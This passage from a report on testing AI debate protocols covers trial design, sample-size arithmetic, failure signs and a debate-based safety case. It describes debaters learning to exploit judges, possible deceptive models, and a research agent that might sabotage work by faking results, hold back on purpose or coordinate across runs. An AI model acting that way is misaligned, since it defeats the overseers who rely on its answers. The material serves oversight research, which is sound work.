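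An organiser can limit this influence by giving the decision-maker only the verdict, though that also removes the reasons for it. If people need to read the debate, the organiser can ask them about related matters before and after, much as Carro and colleagues did with a second question. In the bridge case, judges would estimate beforehand how likely it was that poor maintenance had caused the damage. If many became more confident of this after a debate only about safety, someone should check the maintenance records before anyone acts on that belief.

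## Testing a debate protocol before relying on it

Intelligence services adopted devil's advocates and hypothesis matrices in response to failures, mostly without testing them first. An organisation that wants to use AI debate can test it before relying on its verdicts. It can draw on the record in intelligence to decide what to look for, though the two settings differ in important ways.

### What carries over from intelligence work

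An analyst playing devil's advocate may hold back to spare her colleagues, but a model trained to win debates may learn tricks that fool the judge.

Sincerity matters less in AI debate, because a judge who hears two copies of one model argue assigned sides can rely only on their arguments.

The biggest advantage of AI debate is that researchers can repeat it. A developer can run a hundred debates on the same question under different rules, whereas there is no way to test how a different devil's advocate in Israel's military intelligence would have done in September 2023.

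Researchers can test a debate protocol on questions that experts have already settled, whereas historians waited decades for the Soviet records they needed to check intelligence estimates. This advantage is limited, though, because the test questions always differ somewhat from the unsettled ones that people want debate for.

Unlike the officials of 1976, a model acting as judge has no career to protect, but it may make the same mistakes as the debaters because it was trained on similar text. The developer may also want the trial to succeed, so someone else should decide whether it succeeded.

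Most debate experiments offer two answers, one of them correct. Intelligence questions often have several plausible answers, and the right one may be missing from the list. Suppose the list includes the right answer 80 percent of the time, and the judge picks it in 85 percent of those cases. The procedure is then right only 68 percent of the time, but a trial that always includes the right answer would show 85 percent accuracy.

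| Finding | Design choice | Support for applying it to AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere dissent helps groups more than an appointed advocate does | Whether to use different models that already disagree | By analogy, from experiments on people |
| A team chosen for one view pushed an estimate the wrong way | Give every answer an equally able advocate | Historical, mainly one case |
| Analysts left awkward objections unanswered | Require a reply to each objection | Historical |
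| A matrix can distract analysts from base rates | Tell the judge how often such answers are right | By analogy, from experiments on analysts |
| Combining separate estimates reduces error | Collect verdicts privately, then combine them | Experimental in both settings |
| Debate helps more reliably when debaters have facts the judge lacks | Test with the sources open as well as hidden | Experimental |

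Where the support is historical or by analogy, the organisation should treat the design choice as something to test.

### Designing the trial

Suppose a medicines regulator wants non-specialist staff to check AI-written summaries of clinical trials by reading a debate about whether each summary is accurate. It could test the procedure like this:

1. Collect several hundred summaries and have specialists establish which ones are accurate.
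2. Before gathering any data, write down the main comparison, the number of judgments and the rules for excluding judges.
3. Ask each judge whether a summary is accurate and how confident they are, before they see any argument.
4. Assign the judge at random to one of the five conditions below.
5. Ask for the verdict and the confidence again.
6. In each condition, count corrected and misled verdicts separately, and compare the stated confidence with how often the verdicts were right.

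| Condition | What the judge gets | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The summary, and as much time as a debate takes | Whether argument adds anything to further thought |
| Considering the opposite | The same, with an instruction to list reasons why the first verdict could be wrong | Whether a nearly free exercise does as well |
| Consultancy | One model arguing for one verdict | Whether an opponent adds anything |
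| Debate, assigned sides | Two models, with a coin toss deciding who argues what | Whether a guaranteed case for each verdict helps |
| Debate, chosen sides | Two models that each pick a verdict to defend | Whether forcing a disagreement is worthwhile |

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the approach in step 1 sandwiching. Experimenters cannot yet check whether a protocol raises people to superhuman performance, so they check whether it raises non-experts to expert level. The regulator should use mistakes that models have actually made, since planted errors may be easier to spot. If models will act as judges, the questions should also be new to them. Carro and colleagues suspect that their model judges' training data already contained the relevant facts, leaving little room for debate to help.

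The regulator must count questions on which both models choose the same side, because this will also happen in real use and leaving them out can spoil the comparison. It should record consultancy results separately for right and wrong consultants, so that it can calculate accuracy for whatever consultant error rate it expects. Giving a first verdict may also make judges reluctant to change their minds. The regulator can check this by skipping step 3 for a random fifth of the judges.

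A small pilot can show whether the full trial is worth running by checking whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate also uses more computation than consultancy, which could explain any gain over consultancy. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adding a second consultant on programming problems matched debate's computation, but debate still did better.

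The regulator should also calculate how often judges would have been right if they had always accepted the model's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people each answer four hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. Participants could question a model that they knew was usually right, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. That half gave the right final answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others. The difference could be due to chance, and the model alone was right 75 percent of the time.

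Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, because they followed the model less readily. But their Brier score was worse (0.376 against 0.329), so their probabilities were less reliable overall. A regulator that mainly wants to catch a model's mistakes might still accept that tradeoff.

A developer that will train models on the judge's verdicts also needs to know whether the protocol rewards models more for defending true answers than false ones. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring this with the agent score difference, which is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model defends it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model defends that. Suppose a consultant gets the judge to 80 percent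 for a true answer and 60 percent for a false one. The difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or 0.29, a small advantage for the truth. If a debate leaves the judge at 70 percent for the true answer and 30 percent for the false one, the difference is 0.85.

In a small demonstration on 100 school mathematics problems, debate scored best on this measure and consultancy scored lower than the judge working alone. The measure depends on today's models realistically imitating dishonesty when researchers ask them to, and a model that was actually deceptive might deceive more skillfully.

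### How many judgments the trial needs

The usual standard is 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. With that standard, a trial will detect a real effect of the chosen size 80 percent of the time, and will report a difference where none exists 5 percent of the time. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies in two conditions and *p̄* is their average, the number of judgments needed in each condition is

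*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 60 to 70 percent, this is (1.322 + 0.564)² / 0.1², or about 356. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number.

| Rise in accuracy | Judgments per condition |
|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | 1,471 |
| 60% to 70% | 356 |
| 60% to 75% | 152 |
| 60% to 80% | 82 |

With 25 judgments per condition, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If verdicts are either right or wrong, that means a rise in accuracy from 60 to about 93 percent. The test of ACH on 50 British analysts had groups of this size, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

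Carro and colleagues planned for at least 200 people, 20 for each combination of protocol and starting belief. With 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, they could reliably detect a gap in final accuracy of about 21 points or more, but the gap they observed was 9 points.

Five conditions of 356 judgments each come to 1,780. Comparing debate with each of the other four also makes a false result by chance more likely. Testing each comparison at the 1.25 percent level corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 506 judgments per condition, or 2,530 in all. An organisation that can't collect that many should drop some conditions instead of shrinking them all. It should keep the direct-answer condition, because without it nobody can tell whether the argument helped.

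Comparing each judge's verdicts before and after debate takes fewer people. If debate corrects 16 of every 100 verdicts and misleads the judge on 6, about 171 judgments are enough to detect the improvement. Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the verdicts that changed. Theirs split 19 to 4. Coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 0.3 percent of the time, or 2.8 percent after correction for the study's other tests. But judges might also have improved by thinking for longer, so the regulator still has to compare debate with the direct answer.

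### Repeated judges and repeated questions

These numbers hold only if every judgment is independent. If 45 judges each assess eight summaries, the regulator has 360 judgments, but a careless judge will be careless on all eight. The correction, as for correlated votes on a panel, is to divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is now the number of judgments per judge and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 360 judgments are equivalent to about 212 independent ones. To compensate, the regulator would need about 605 judgments per condition, from 76 judges.

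Repeated questions cause the same problem. If ten people judge each of 36 summaries, and verdicts on the same summary have a correlation of 0.2, the 360 judgments provide about as much information as 129 independent ones. Asking a model judge the same question a thousand times gives a precise estimate for that question but very little information about how the judge would do on others.

The regulator should therefore use many summaries and include each one in every condition, with different judges in each condition. A hard summary then lowers accuracy in every condition and does not favour one protocol. This does not remove the problem entirely, because debate may help on some summaries and do harm on others.

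The analysis has to allow for any remaining repetition. Recchia and colleagues planned statistical models that gave each participant and each question its own baseline, but some of these models failed to produce usable estimates, so they also reported simpler ones without those baselines. Carro and colleagues used a more robust method for people who had discussed a debate in the same chat room. They calculated the net change in right answers for each room, then randomly flipped the signs of these totals to see how large a change chance could produce. The regulator could do the same with judges or summaries in place of rooms.

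### Signs of failure

People may become more confident without becoming more accurate, as they did after consultancy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. The regulator can correct for overconfidence by adjusting stated probabilities to match past results, as an intelligence service does with its forecasts. If confident verdicts are no more accurate than doubtful ones, the regulator should stop using confidence to weight votes or choose which cases need a second look.

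Another sign is that the better speaker wins whichever side it argues. To check, the regulator can run each question twice with the sides swapped. Suppose model A wins 85 percent of debates when it defends the right answer and 65 percent when it defends the wrong one. The judge is then right in 60 percent of debates but sides with A in 75 percent. Using two copies of the same model removes the difference in skill. Equal word limits and evidence the judge can check should help too. If the judge still prefers polished false answers to plain true ones, the protocol needs a better judge.

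The gains from debate may also disappear when the judge can see the sources, which would suggest that the debaters mainly helped the judge find information. In that case, the regulator could give its staff the full trial report and a good way to search it, and use debate only for reports that are confidential or too long to read.

Worsening results during training are the hardest failure to notice because the debaters' reward keeps rising. A developer should test regularly on questions with known answers that were kept out of training. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. It falls if the judge becomes either too lenient or too harsh. If the coefficient falls while the reward rises, the developer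 should return to the last version before the drop and change the rules or the judge before continuing.

Because training can teach debaters to exploit the judge, a successful trial with untrained debaters is poor evidence about trained ones.

### What a safety case would have to show

The most detailed published guidance, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), involves much more than a trial. It outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for instance by faking results. Developers would train the agent through debate and let it work in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time. The agent would then hand over a paper, and the developers would reset the data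 centre. To make the safety case, the company would have to establish four claims.

| Claim | Proposed evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | Proof that good play is feasible, diminishing returns from more training, and signs that the agent is not avoiding strategies that would earn more | Nobody knows how to get reliable evidence that it is not holding back |
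| Good debating means correct answers, apart from a small share of errors | Proofs about the protocol, and trial debates that measure judges' errors | Results may not carry over to questions that nobody can check |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training on debates about the agent's real work | This fails where a few errors can do great harm |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Analysis of how many bad actions serious sabotage would take | The agent may learn more harmful actions, or separate runs may coordinate |

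A trial like the regulator's supports only part of the second claim. The maximum acceptable error rate depends on the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and sabotage requires five bad ones. If errors are independent, the chance of at least five is about 0.4 percent at an error rate of 0.1 percent and about 97 percent at a rate of 1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, testers would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen actions and find no errors.

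The agent's error rate can be lower than the judge's because a judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out over many training debates, though mistakes that judges share do not. If every judge is wrong on a random 20 percent of verdicts, the true answer still earns more reward on every question. But if all the judges are wrong about the same 20 percent of questions, the agent learns the wrong answers to those. Researchers can tell these cases apart in a trial by giving some of the questions to ten or more judges each, in addition to the main sample.

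In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai objects that experiments cannot establish a judge's error rate on questions that have no known answer. No trial can fully meet this objection, but Recchia and colleagues suggest testing whether a protocol keeps working as questions get harder and models get more capable. If its benefit shrinks steadily as questions approach the limit of what experts can settle, nobody should expect the protocol to help beyond that limit.

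Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques cannot support a strong argument of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that AI researchers tend to write safety cases to justify a finished system. In established safety engineering, the case instead guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life. For the regulator, this would mean listing, before building anything, the ways a debate could mislead its staff. It would also mean repeating the trial whenever the regulator changes the debaters, the judges or the kind of summary they check.
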